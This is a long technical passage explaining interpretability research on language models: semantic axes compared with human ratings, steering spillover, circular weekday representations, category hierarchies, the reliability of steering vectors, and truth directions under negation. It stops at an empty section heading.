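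The relations between scales might have depended on the 20 concepts, so Osgood and colleagues ran a second experiment without concepts. They showed 40 other students two pairs of adjectives, such as sharp-dull and relaxed-tense, and asked whether "relaxed" or "tense" went better with "sharp". The evaluation factor was almost the same as before, with a similarity of 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. Potency (0.63) and activity (0.74) matched less well, even though the researchers had rotated the new factors to fit the old ones as closely as possible.

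The share of variance that three factors explain depends heavily on the choice of scales. Osgood and colleagues had taken most of the 50 scales from the adjectives that students produced most often, and nearly half of the most common adjectives were evaluative. For a later analysis, they drew 76 scales from Roget's Thesaurus and discarded near-duplicates beforehand. The same three factors still dominated, but they explained much less of the variance. The book compares the scales to pins in a pincushion. A factor that runs through a thick bundle of pins accounts for many scales at once, and discarding near-duplicates had thinned the bundles.

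### Building the axes

Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, looked for this structure in two of Meta's Llama models. Their human data came from a recent online survey of 1,750 people, roughly representative of the US population. Each person rated some of the word-scale combinations, and each combination received 24 ratings on average. The 360 words and 20 of the scales came from a 1958 study. The survey added 16 scales, many of them social, such as free-unfree. Kozlowski and Boutyline left out four scales that were too similar to others, leaving 32.

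To get a vector for each word, they put it into four prompts. One asked the model to tell the user about the word, two asked for associations with it, and one asked for a definition and supplied the start of the answer. They saved the activations at layer 8 of Llama 3.2 3B (about 30% of depth) and layer 40 of Llama 3.1 70B (50%), averaged them over all the tokens of each prompt, and then averaged the four results. They made each semantic axis from ten pairs of antonyms, such as good and bad or great and terrible:

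```
axis = (1/10) Σ_j (positive word_j − negative word_j)
```

This is a difference-of-means vector with single words in place of texts. The subtraction cancels what the two words in a pair share, including the wording of the prompts. Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, had used the same construction on an older kind of word vector, and their projections had a median correlation of 0.47 with human ratings. The median fell to 0.06 when they projected words onto only one end of each scale, for instance onto the words for "large" without subtracting those for "small".

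In Llama, the projections of the 360 words correlated with the human ratings on every scale, with correlations above 0.8 for the best scales and above 0.3 for the worst. The correlations were slightly higher in the smaller model. Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 32 billion parameters gave similar results. Kozlowski and Boutyline chose the two depths after preliminary tests showed where the structure was clear, so their results describe favourable layers rather than typical ones.

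### Angles between the axes

People who rate a word as beautiful also tend to rate it as good. A model could reproduce both sets of ratings with two perpendicular axes, provided that the words themselves happened to lie in the right places. It could also have axes that point in similar directions. To distinguish these possibilities, Kozlowski and Boutyline computed the correlation between two axes across the 360 projected words, and also the cosine between the axes themselves. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the word vectors, the covariance of the words' projections onto axes a and b is

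```
cov = aᵀ Σ b
```

If the words were spread equally in all directions, the correlation would equal the cosine. They are not, so the correlation, unlike the cosine, depends partly on which words the survey included. The cosine is therefore the counterpart of Osgood's experiment with adjectives alone.

Both measures closely followed the correlations between scales in the survey. An earlier study of token embeddings, the vectors with which the stream begins, found that the cosines between axes had a correlation of 0.76 with the survey's correlations between scales (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025, *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*). Many pairs of axes in Google's Gemma 3 12B were nearly perpendicular, but many others had cosines between 0.1 and 0.3, far higher than random directions would give.

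Superposition alone would not produce this pattern, since the 3,072 dimensions of the smaller Llama have plenty of room for 32 perpendicular axes. Kozlowski and Boutyline think the overlap is useful. They cite an argument from the 1980s that when related concepts share part of their representation, whatever a network learns about one automatically carries over to the other.

However, a single shared factor could account for much of the match. If the axes had only evaluation in common, two strongly evaluative scales would be closely related in both the survey and the model, and two neutral scales would be weakly related in both. The survey and the model could then match quite well across the 496 pairs of axes even if the model had nothing like potency or activity.

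### Three components, and how far they match

Principal component analysis can show whether the axes share more than one factor. If all 32 axes were perpendicular and equally long, any three components would explain 9.4% of the variance. The first three components of the raw axis vectors explained more than 45% in the 3B model and more than 33% in the 70B model. For the projections of the 360 words, the first three components explained over 70%. This share is expected to be higher because the words vary most in a few directions, and every axis partly aligned with one of those directions picks up the same variation.

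The first component ran from positive to negative in both the survey and the models. The second and third matched less closely, so Kozlowski and Boutyline used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted mix of the model's three components that best matches a mix of the survey's three, then the next two best matches. All three correlations were high. With only 32 scales, though, two unrelated sets of three components would typically give correlations of about 0.3, so some of the agreement comes from the method itself.

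Rotating the components is reasonable because, when two components explain similar amounts of variance, small changes in the data can turn them within the plane they share. Osgood and colleagues rotated their factors too. The models and the survey have a similar three-dimensional subspace, but evaluation is the only direction within it that appears in both without rotation. The results therefore don't show that Llama has a main direction for potency and another for activity. In the 2025 study, the second component of the Gemma embeddings was closer to vibrancy, running from words like "plain" and "slow" to words like "spicy" and "charming".

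These results also don't show that meaning in Llama is three-dimensional. An analysis of 32 axes can find at most 32 dimensions, however many the model uses. The pincushion problem applies here too, because adding more evaluative scales would make the first component explain more of the variance. The comparison with the survey is sounder than the percentages themselves, because the survey and the Llama analysis used the same scales.

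Sampling noise works in the other direction. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, computed difference-of-means vectors for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, such as hardiness and helplessness, from pairs of synthetic stories. With eight stories on each side, a vector could already separate new stories well, but two vectors made from different sets of eight had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47. The cosine rose above 0.9 with 128 stories. Ten antonym pairs are also a small sample, although single words probably vary less than stories. *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space* (2024) treats the choice of such words as a source of noise and combines them with human ratings to reduce it. Independent noise in two axes makes them look more nearly perpendicular than they are, so the true overlap between Llama's axes may be larger than the measured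 one. (If the antonym lists for two scales had words in common, that would push the cosine up instead.)

### Pushing "piano" towards beautiful

So far, all of this evidence comes from reading the vectors. To find out whether the overlap affects what the model does, Kozlowski and Boutyline steered one axis and measured the others. They illustrate the procedure with the word "piano". The prompt asks whether the model associates "piano" more with soft or with hard, and the start of an answer follows, so that the next token should be one of the two adjectives. From the scores of the two tokens they computed the probability of "soft" relative to "hard". Then they ran the prompt again after adding the beautiful-ugly axis to the vectors at the word "piano":

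```
w′ = w + 0.33 |w| f
```

Here w is the original vector and f is the beautiful-ugly axis scaled to length 1. If s is the soft-hard axis, also of length 1, the word's projection onto it becomes

```
w′ · s = w · s + 0.33 |w| cos(f, s)
```

With a cosine of 0.3, the push towards beautiful would also move "piano" towards soft by about a tenth of the vector's length. This follows from arithmetic and would be true even if the model used neither axis, so the test is whether the answer changes. The researchers changed the stream only at the word itself, not at the last token, where the model produces its answer. The intervention therefore could not raise the score of "soft" directly, and later layers had to carry the change from the word to the answer.

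They repeated this with every pair of axes and all 360 words, steering in both directions. The larger the cosine between two axes, the more steering along one changed the answers on the other, and the sign of the cosine predicted the direction of the change. This is good evidence that later layers respond to the part the axes share. But because the steering was so strong and there was no ablation, it doesn't show how much those layers depend on the shared part in ordinary text.

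The spillover was much smaller in the 70B model, but steering along an axis also had about ten times less effect on that axis's own scale. Kozlowski and Boutyline conclude that the large model is harder to steer in general. They steered at only one of its 80 layers, and other layers may be able to restore the original meaning from the surrounding tokens. The smaller spillover therefore may not show that larger models keep their concepts further apart, though the lower share of variance in the first three components would fit that explanation.

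Measuring effects in probabilities may exaggerate the difference. If "soft" and "hard" start out equally likely, raising the score of "soft" by 0.4 increases its probability by about 10 percentage points. If "soft" starts at 99%, the same change adds only a third of a point, so a model that gives more confident answers will seem harder to steer. Many effects in the smallest Qwen3 model clustered near zero for this reason, and the cluster disappeared when the researchers measured changes in scores instead.

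Spillover matters to anyone who wants to change one property of a model's output and leave the rest alone. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) cites a case in which steering towards positive sentiment also made a model refuse fewer harmful requests. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) found cosines of 0.7 to 0.85 between some directions for values and proposes a correction. One collects the cosines between all the directions in a matrix G. Steering with strengths α changes the projections by Gα, so to produce a desired change t one sets

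```
α = G⁻¹ t
```

If two axes have a cosine of 0.3, raising the projection onto the first by 1 without changing the projection onto the second takes a push of 1.10 along the first and −0.33 along the second.

The correction keeps the projections separate, but it may also change what the steered concept means. If beautiful things tend to seem soft, steering towards beautiful while holding softness fixed produces an unusual kind of beauty. In the 2025 study, Kozlowski and colleagues tried a related method called whitening, which transforms the whole space so that tokens vary equally in every direction. Whitening reduces spillover effectively, but it lowered the average correlation with human ratings by about 20%. At least some of the overlap it removes therefore seems to be part of what the words mean to people.

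### What the middle layers add

The 2025 study found most of this structure in the token embeddings, before any layer or any context could have contributed.

| | Token embeddings | Middle layers |
|---|---|---|
| Study | Kozlowski and colleagues | Kozlowski and Boutyline |
| Main models | Gemma 3 1B, 12B and 27B | Llama 3.2 3B and 3.1 70B |
| Words and scales | 301 and 28 | 360 and 32 |
| Correlation with human ratings | 0.3 to 0.7 | above 0.3 to above 0.8 |
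| Variance of projections in the first three components | 40 to 55% | over 70% |
| Spillover in proportion to cosine | yes | yes |

The middle layers match the survey somewhat better than the embeddings do, but the two studies differ in too many ways to say how much of the gain is due to depth. They used different main models, and the later study averaged over four prompts, which reduces noise. Llama's own embeddings matched the survey somewhat less well than Gemma's, which suggests that Llama's layers add something. But some of the agreement in the middle layers may be carried over from the embeddings.

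Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, trained linear probes at every layer of ten models to predict 58 properties of words, most of them from human ratings or tests. They scored each probe by how much more variance it explained than the same probe trained on shuffled labels. The score rose for all 58 properties, by a median of 0.11, when the models read the words in sentences rather than alone. It then stayed at 80 to 90% of its peak through much of the network. The last layer was never the best. Word frequency was easiest to predict in early layers, while concreteness and pleasantness peaked later. The choice between layer 8 and layer 40 therefore probably matters less than it might seem, at least for probes, which can adapt to each layer, unlike a fixed recipe with ten antonym pairs.

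Unlike a table of embeddings, layers can adjust a word's meaning to its context. The embedding of "bass" is the same in a sentence about fishing as in one about music. People's scales also change with context. Osgood and colleagues describe a study in which navy sonar operators rated sonar sounds, and low went with good, whereas high goes with good for social concepts. Kozlowski and Boutyline's prompts present each word without such a context, so their results don't show whether the projections in Llama shift in the same way. Testing the same words in different contexts would be a better test of what the middle layers contribute than a slightly higher correlation.

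### Human psychology or the statistics of text

Llama learned from text, so its axes might reflect only which words people tend to write near one another. Such patterns alone can partly predict human ratings, as Grand and colleagues found using vectors from GloVe, a 2014 method that uses only counts of how often words occur together. Each of their 52 tests compared projections of these vectors with people's ratings of one category on one property, such as animals by size. The correlation was above 0.5 in about half of the tests.

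The correlation with human ratings was 0.94 for first names by gender but −0.15 for cities by cost. Grand and colleagues found that disagreement among the raters didn't explain the poor results. Joseph and Morgan (2020) found a similar unevenness when they compared word vectors with surveys of beliefs about kinds of people. The vectors matched the surveys well on average over 17 dimensions of social meaning, but much better for gender than for race. Word counts therefore capture some human associations and miss others that people hold just as firmly.

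These findings make co-occurrence the simplest explanation for much of what Kozlowski and Boutyline found, but they don't rule out a real resemblance to human psychology. What people associate with words affects which words they put together when they write. The survey and the model could agree because both reflect the same associations, and a correlation between them can't show more than that.

People may have acquired those associations differently than the model did. Osgood and colleagues suggest that people link low notes with large size because large objects make lower sounds, so anyone who can see and hear encounters the two together. A text-only model can learn the link only from descriptions. The same arrangement of scales can have different origins, and it does not show whether the model experiences anything as pleasant or threatening. The same is true of emotion vectors, whose main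 directions also include pleasantness and intensity.

The most useful comparisons would use ratings that people agree on but that word co-occurrence counts don't predict, such as how expensive cities are. If Llama's middle layers ordered the cities as people do, while GloVe and Llama's own embeddings did not, the layers would have added knowledge that simple co-occurrence doesn't provide. The results for the survey's 360 words can't show whether the layers add such knowledge, because Kozlowski and Boutyline didn't compare the layers with a count-based method on the same words and scales.

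## Days of the week, category hierarchies and the limits of single directions

A scale such as soft to hard has two ends, so a single direction can represent it. The days of the week have an order but no ends, because Monday comes after Sunday. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reported that some language models arrange the seven days around a circle, and the twelve months around another. The weekday circle became the standard counterexample to the strong linear representation hypothesis, under which every feature a model uses is a direction.

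### Finding the circle

Engels and colleagues started from sparse autoencoders, which rebuild an activation out of candidate feature directions. If a model stores a concept in a plane, an autoencoder tends to learn many directions within that plane, with high cosines between them. They therefore grouped the directions by cosine, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and ran principal component analysis on the result. In GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, separate groups showed the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century in calendar order around a circle. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months. The circle usually appeared in the second and third components. The first tracked intensity, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

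With Monday at 0 degrees, each day lies 360/7, or about 51.4, degrees beyond the one before:

```
day k = (cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))        Monday: k = 0, Tuesday: k = 1, …
```

If we keep only the first coordinate, the projection onto Monday's direction, Monday scores 1, Tuesday and Sunday both score 0.62, Wednesday and Saturday −0.22, and Thursday and Friday −0.90. Projecting onto a line at another angle would break the ties, but no line can keep the days in order and also put Sunday next to Monday.

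Two directions are enough to represent the circle, but they might just be two ordinary features. Engels and colleagues call a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation of its axes splits it into parts that vary independently or parts that are never active together. A location feature might split into latitude and longitude, which vary independently. A dog breed feature might split into one part per breed, since a text about poodles leaves the parts for other breeds at zero. The coordinates of a point on the circle depend on each other. If the first is −0.22, the second must be 0.97 or −0.97, and rotating the axes doesn't remove this dependence. Real activations meet this definition only approximately, so the team scored 1,000 groups of GPT-2 directions for irreducibility. The three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th.

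### Changing the day

To find out whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 weekday prompts correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29. Both did better on months, where Mistral got 125 of 144 right and Llama got 143. GPT-2 got only 8 of the 49 weekday prompts right, although it has the circle too.

The problem is easy if the days are treated as angles. With Monday at 0 degrees, adding two days means adding 102.9 degrees, which gives Wednesday. Friday is at 205.7 degrees, and adding four days adds another 205.7, for a total of 411.4. Subtracting a full turn leaves 51.4 degrees, which is Tuesday.

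Engels and colleagues trained a linear probe to map the activation at the day's token to the two coordinates of the circle. They then moved the point to another day and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts. If they moved Monday to Thursday, the model should answer "two days from Monday" with "Saturday". In early layers, this intervention shifted the scores towards the new answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. The effect faded at layers 15 to 17, where attention copies the day to the last token. When they moved the point off the circle, Mistral's answer still changed with the point's angle.

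So the models read the day from this plane, but the experiment doesn't show that they add angles. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B uses ordinary addition instead. When asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. Their evidence comes from transferring part of the layer 18 activation between prompts. When they moved it from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they moved it from the August question into an addition problem, the model tended to answer 14 or 114, and never a month. Counting answers like 114, it gave the expected sum in over 60% of cases. At the last token, where the addition happens, they could not reliably find a circle of months until layers 22 to 25.

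Llama represents the sum itself as angles on a different set of circles, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, so 14 is four tenths of the way round the period-10 circle. In layer 18, 28 neurons account for most of that layer's contribution to the calculation, and switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. The two studies fit together, with the weekday circle encoding which day the question is about and a general-purpose adder then computing the sum. But they tested different models, and Feucht and colleagues caution that the mechanism may be particular to Llama 3.1 8B.

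### Between Monday and Tuesday

If the circle represented time, late on Monday would lie between Monday and Tuesday. Engels and colleagues saw such a shift in Mistral when they put "very early" or "very late" before the day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (*Spokes, not a Ring*, 2026) reproduced the shift in Llama 3.1 8B, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather, such as "notably dusty", produced shifts of about the same size.

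They also steered Llama 3.1 8B on prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A push of the same size towards "early" or "late", in a direction outside the plane, shifted the prediction by one to two hours. The model therefore represents time of day outside that plane.

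When a sentence left the day uncertain, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", activations moved from one day straight towards the centre of the circle, so they didn't fill the gaps between days either. In excerpts from web pages, the surrounding text shifted all seven days together. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted this common shift, seven separate clusters remained.

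The circular arrangement is real, but the stretches between the days seem to be empty. Days are an easy case for this conclusion because they are discrete. Continuous concepts such as colour or age might fill their curves, but Gupta and colleagues leave these to later work.

### Animals, mammals and dogs

Categories inside other categories pose a different problem for single directions. "Mammal" has no natural opposite, so one can't build its direction from antonyms, and it should be related in some definite way to "animal" above it and "dog" below. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, represent a feature such as is-an-animal by a vector with a definite length as well as a direction. Their theory says that the step from a category to one of its subcategories is perpendicular to the category:

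```
(v_mammal − v_animal) · v_animal = 0
(v_dog − v_mammal) · v_mammal = 0
```

For example, let animal be (2, 0, 0), mammal (2, 1, 0) and dog (2, 1, 1). The vectors for animal and mammal point in similar directions, with a cosine of 0.89, but the step between them, (0, 1, 0), is perpendicular to animal. Adding that step makes a vector more mammal-like without changing its projection onto animal. One could therefore turn a mammal into a reptile without making it more like a plant. Categories at the same level form the corners of a simplex, the generalisation of a triangle, so mammal, bird, reptile and fish would form a tetrahedron.

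Park and colleagues tested this in Google's Gemma model on 957 categories from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy. The steps were nearly perpendicular to the parent categories, as predicted. However, the vectors came from the unembedding matrix, so the result concerns the model's output vocabulary rather than its middle layers, and it covers only concepts that the vocabulary expresses in a single token. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) addresses both limits with linear maps from a member's vector at an earlier layer to its category's vector at a later one. These maps also work for multi-token names such as Babe Ruth.

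Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, object that the same right angles appear practically everywhere, including where they should not. Simple averages show how this can happen. Take 20 unrelated words whose vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, call them a category, and call any five of them a subcategory. Then

```
v_sub · v_cat = 5 / (5 × 20) = 0.05
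v_cat · v_cat = 20 / (20 × 20) = 0.05
```

The two products are equal, so the step from category to subcategory is exactly perpendicular to the category, even though the words have nothing in common. Park and colleagues used a more complex estimate than an average, but their word lists are nested the same way.

A comparison with random vectors doesn't settle the matter. Lee and colleagues point out that if a random vector r replaces the parent category, v_mammal · r is close to zero, so (v_mammal − r) · r is close to −|r|². For vectors of equal length, that gives a cosine of about −0.7. The real categories look special next to this figure only because subtracting r makes it negative.

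The evidence that language models represent category hierarchies is stronger than the evidence that they do so with perpendicular directions. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) derives the hierarchy from how often words appear near one another. In word2vec, an older method that learns word vectors from neighbouring words, the first principal components separate the broad branches of WordNet, and later ones separate finer branches. Language models show the same pattern, which doesn't require concept directions to be exactly perpendicular.

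### The argument over linearity

There are two good reasons to expect features to lie along directions, but both allow for planes as well. Blocks read the stream by matrix multiplication, so they need only one row of the matrix to read a feature that lies along a direction, while a tangled feature would need more processing first. Two rows can read the two coordinates of the weekday circle just as easily. Normalisation also makes it hard for a model to store different concepts at different distances along the same line.

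In their September 2026 survey, Lee and colleagues sorted papers by how each used the hypothesis. Some papers appear in more than one row.

| Use of the hypothesis | Papers |
|---|---|
| Theoretical support | 4 |
| Supporting examples | 11 |
| Counterexamples | 6 |
| Analysis of when it holds | 1 |
| Statistical tests | 2 |
| Critical discussion | 7 |
| Assumption in a theory | 5 |
| Assumption that justifies a method | 38 |

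Besides the circles, the counterexamples include spirals for numbers and for the periodic table, and concentric shells that store token positions in a recurrent network (an older design than the transformer). The ratio of 11 to 6 is weak evidence of what share of features is linear, because it counts papers, and researchers choose which features to test. The last row is more informative, because it shows that far more papers assume the hypothesis than test it.

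Whether a relation is linear may depend on how often the words it connects occur together in the training data. One paper that Lee and colleagues discuss found that relations between words that often occur together, such as country and capital, tended to be linear, while those between words that do so less often, such as company and chief executive, did not. If that holds generally, the same kind of concept could be linear for common examples but not for obscure ones.

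Lee and colleagues propose replacing the general hypothesis with specific claims that experiments can refute. Each claim would specify the model, layer, feature and data, and whether it concerns reading the feature or the model's use of it. A feature is linearly represented if some linear map predicts it within a stated error. The weekday circle meets this definition if the feature is defined as the pair of coordinates on the circle, because the probe Engels and colleagues used is a linear map.

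In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue that the hypothesis is a family of claims that differ in what counts as the same representation. Suppose we ignore normalisation, double the first coordinate of every activation and adjust the later layers to compensate. A steering vector (1, 1) becomes (2, 1), because it is a difference between activations. A probe with weights (1, 1) must become (0.5, 1) to give the same readings. The cosine between the two falls from 1 to 0.8, although the model behaves exactly as before.

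A linear probe can therefore read this property in both versions of the model, but the probe and the steering vector point the same way in only one. The stretch turns a circle into an ellipse, but a plane remains a plane, so Yao and colleagues consider a concept that occupies a plane compatible with linearity. Their argument also turns the dispute over hierarchies into a question about which way of measuring angles makes the categories perpendicular.

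*How to Track Your Tangent Space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, November 2026) connects the curved cases to the linear ones by describing an activation as a sum of concept vectors with varying strengths. The activations fill a flat region if two strengths vary freely, but may lie on a curve if the strengths are strongly correlated. For example, strengths a and b that always satisfy a² + b² = 1 trace out part of a circle, even though each concept has its own direction.

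This suggests a way to separate the two kinds of content. When a linear feature grows stronger, its vector gets longer without turning, so the change is along the vector itself. When a point moves around a circle centered on zero, the change is at right angles to its vector. At (0.6, 0.8), for example, the direction of change is (−0.8, 0.6), and the dot product of the two is 0. Mackey and colleagues estimate the directions in which activations can change locally, then split each activation into the part along those directions and the part perpendicular to them.

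One test of the method used a small network that had learned two tasks, one that uses circles and one that uses directions. Keeping only the linear part, which lies along the directions of change, reduced performance on the circular task to chance and left the directional task nearly intact. Keeping only the perpendicular part had the reverse effect. In three language models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, most of the interpretable content was in the linear part, except on tasks with a known curved structure. The split is only approximate and depends on which point is treated as zero. The lens used to measure interpretable content is also a linear map, so it may favour linear content.

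Part of the dispute is therefore about definitions. Whether the weekday circle refutes the hypothesis depends on whether "linear" means one-dimensional, and no experiment can decide that. Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in the sense that they lie in a flat plane. Whether seven clusters in a plane count as one feature or seven is also partly a matter of definition.

Other disagreements are about facts. Nobody knows how many features need more than one dimension. Engels and colleagues found few that they could interpret, but could not tell whether such features are rare or their method missed them. Two other empirical questions are whether truth has a single direction, as many researchers suppose, and whether nested categories are closer to perpendicular than nested lists of random words are.

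### Where steering vectors fail

These facts matter for steering because the usual method adds the same vector whatever the input. On a circle, no single vector can move every day to the next. The step from Monday to Tuesday points almost the opposite way from the step from Thursday to Friday. The seven steps add up to zero because they lead back to the start, so a difference-of-means vector for "one day later", averaged over the week, would be zero.

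Many behaviours may have a milder version of this problem. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis that Joschka Braun completed in 2025 and released more widely in 2026, examines 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Earlier work with the same model, Llama 2 7B Chat, had found that steering usually helped on average but did nothing, or the opposite of what was intended, on some inputs. For each question, Braun took the difference d_i between the activations for the answer that shows the behaviour and the answer that doesn't. The steering vector v is the average of these differences. Two measurements predicted how well it would work:

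```
agreement = average of cos(d_i, v)
d′ = (μ₊ − μ₋) / σ
```

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the average projections onto v with and without the behaviour, and σ is the typical spread around them. Steering was more reliable for behaviours with high agreement and for those with a high d′, where the two groups of activations overlapped little along v.

For example, if half the differences are (1, 3) and half are (1, −3), v is (1, 0) and the agreement is only 0.32. Steering then adds the small part that the inputs share and omits the larger part that depends on the input. Braun also compared vectors from seven ways of writing the training prompts. The vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. This suggests that the success of steering depends more on the behaviour than on the wording of the prompts.

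Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a straight line poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. The correlations fit this explanation but don't prove it. A set of questions that mixes several behaviours, or whose answers differ in irrelevant ways, would also have low agreement. The measurements are useful either way, because a researcher can compute them before steering.

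When a concept lies on a known curve, one can steer along it. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, averaged Llama 3.1 8B's activations for each answer and drew a smooth curve through the averages. They moved the activation from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. On an ideal circle, the straight line from Monday to Thursday passes within 0.22 radii of the centre, where every day is almost equally far away. In the experiment, straight-line steering often made probability jump between days that aren't neighbours, while steering along the curve moved it through Tuesday and Wednesday in order.

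To measure how natural the outputs were, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve to the probabilities that the model produces without steering, and added up the distance from it along each path. Lower numbers are better:

| Task | Straight line | Along the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

On average, steering along the curve was 2.8 times better. A search for activations that would produce the natural sequence of outputs also found paths that followed the activation curve more closely than a straight line did.

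Gupta and colleagues found that the smooth transitions between days depend on which layer one steers at. Wurgaft and colleagues intervened at layer 28 of 32, close to the output, where changing the activation changes the probabilities fairly directly. When Gupta and colleagues steered at layer 2 with the same prompts, the output barely changed near each day and then switched quickly to the next. Steering along the curve can therefore produce a smooth mixture of Monday and Tuesday in the output even if the model's earlier layers represent no day in between.

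The method also requires examples with known values to fit the curve. Days and ages have such values, but most psychological properties don't. For emotions, whose arrangement seems to be only mildly curved, a straight line may work almost as well. For a behaviour such as flattery, researchers would first have to establish what the intermediate values are.

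## True and false statements

Several groups have reported a truth direction, a single direction in activation space that separates true statements from false ones, and others have found sentences on which it fails. If one direction worked on every subject, researchers could check a statement with one dot product. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) looked for truth directions at every layer and found that they change with depth, the kind of statement, and the task given in the prompt.

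### Earlier claims and the problem of "not"

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers that could tell true statements from false ones using a model's activations. Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that these classifiers failed on negated versions of the same statements. This suggests that the classifiers learned something that only correlates with truth in their training examples.

Marks and Tegmark found in *The Geometry of Truth* that linear probes trained on one topic or sentence structure also worked on others. They added candidate directions to the activations and checked whether this changed the model's own labelling of statements as true or false. Bajwa and Poesio (2026) report in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* that the difference-of-means direction had the largest effect, although logistic regression classified statements better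 in the smallest model.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler offered an explanation in *Truth Is Universal* (2024) for why probes trained on affirmative statements can fail on negated ones. At the layer they studied, true and false statements separated along two directions. The first separated them the same way in affirmative and negated sentences, while the second reversed in negated ones.

### Nine tasks and a probe at every layer

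Poulis and colleagues built nine sets of statements, half of them true and half false. Within each group, the statements in later tasks take more steps to check.

| Task | Example |
|---|---|
| Simple fact | Paris is in France |
| Negated fact | Paris is not in Australia |
| Two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany |
| Counting, two cities | exactly 2 of Paris and Marseille are in France |
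| Counting, five cities | exactly 2 of five listed cities are in Germany |
| Double counting, six cities | exactly 2 of six listed cities are in Germany and 1 in Greece |
| One operation | 37 + 15 = 52 |
| Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |
| Three operations | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 |

The false arithmetic answers were off by at most 10, so they weren't obviously wrong. The models were post-trained versions of Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. The detailed results below come from Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. At each layer, the team trained a linear probe on the activation at the final full stop, using 70% of the statements for training and the rest for testing.

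They scored the probes by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. If two true statements score 3 and 1 and two false ones score 2 and 0, the true statement scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. An AUROC of 0 means the probe ranks every pair the wrong way round, which is possible only if the activations separate the two groups.

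Probes trained on simple facts scored almost perfectly on new simple facts from layer 4 onwards. On negated facts, the same probes had an AUROC near 0 in layers 4 to 10, so they rated true sentences as false and false ones as true. In the middle layers, the probes worked on both kinds of sentence.

### Why the probe inverts

The two directions that Bürger and colleagues described are enough to produce this pattern. Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. Leaving out everything unrelated to truth, the activation is

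```
h = τ g + τ p q
```

where g is the general truth component and q is the polarity-dependent one. In affirmative sentences p is 1, so true and false statements differ along g + q, and the probe learns roughly that direction. In a negated sentence the activation is τ(g − q), and the probe's score is

```
(g + q) · τ(g − q) = τ (|g|² − |q|²)
```

The score has the wrong sign whenever q is longer than g. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance each component explained, which should rise and fall with the squared lengths of q and g. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent component (q) explained about 0.38 and the general component (g) about 0.1, so the formula predicts a score with the wrong sign. At layer 12, each explained about 0.33, and by layer 16 the general component explained more.

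For sentences about cities, the product τp is 1 for both "Paris is in France" (true and affirmative) and "Paris is not in France" (false and negated). With Australia in place of France, it is −1 for both. The component q therefore tracks whether the city is in the country, regardless of what the sentence claims. The early layers seem to register this match, and later ones to combine it with the "not".

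Bürger and colleagues had studied layer 12. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction picture describes a transition in the model's processing, not a general property of truth in language models. The depth of this transition probably varies between models. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, repeated the negation test halfway through the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B. A direction fitted to affirmative sentences scored 0.981 on other affirmative sentences but 0.079 on negated ones, while the general direction scored 0.954 on the negated ones. So the polarity-dependent component in Qwen was still larger than the general one at a relative depth where the general one had become larger in Llama.

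Vicidomini also looked for the main direction of difference between true and false sentences in a mixture of affirmative and negated pairs, without labelling which pairs were affirmative and which were negated. This direction had a cosine of 0.959 with the polarity-dependent direction and 0.157 with the general truth direction, so using the most prominent direction as a general measure of truth would have been a mistake here.

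### Counting, arithmetic and asking for a verdict

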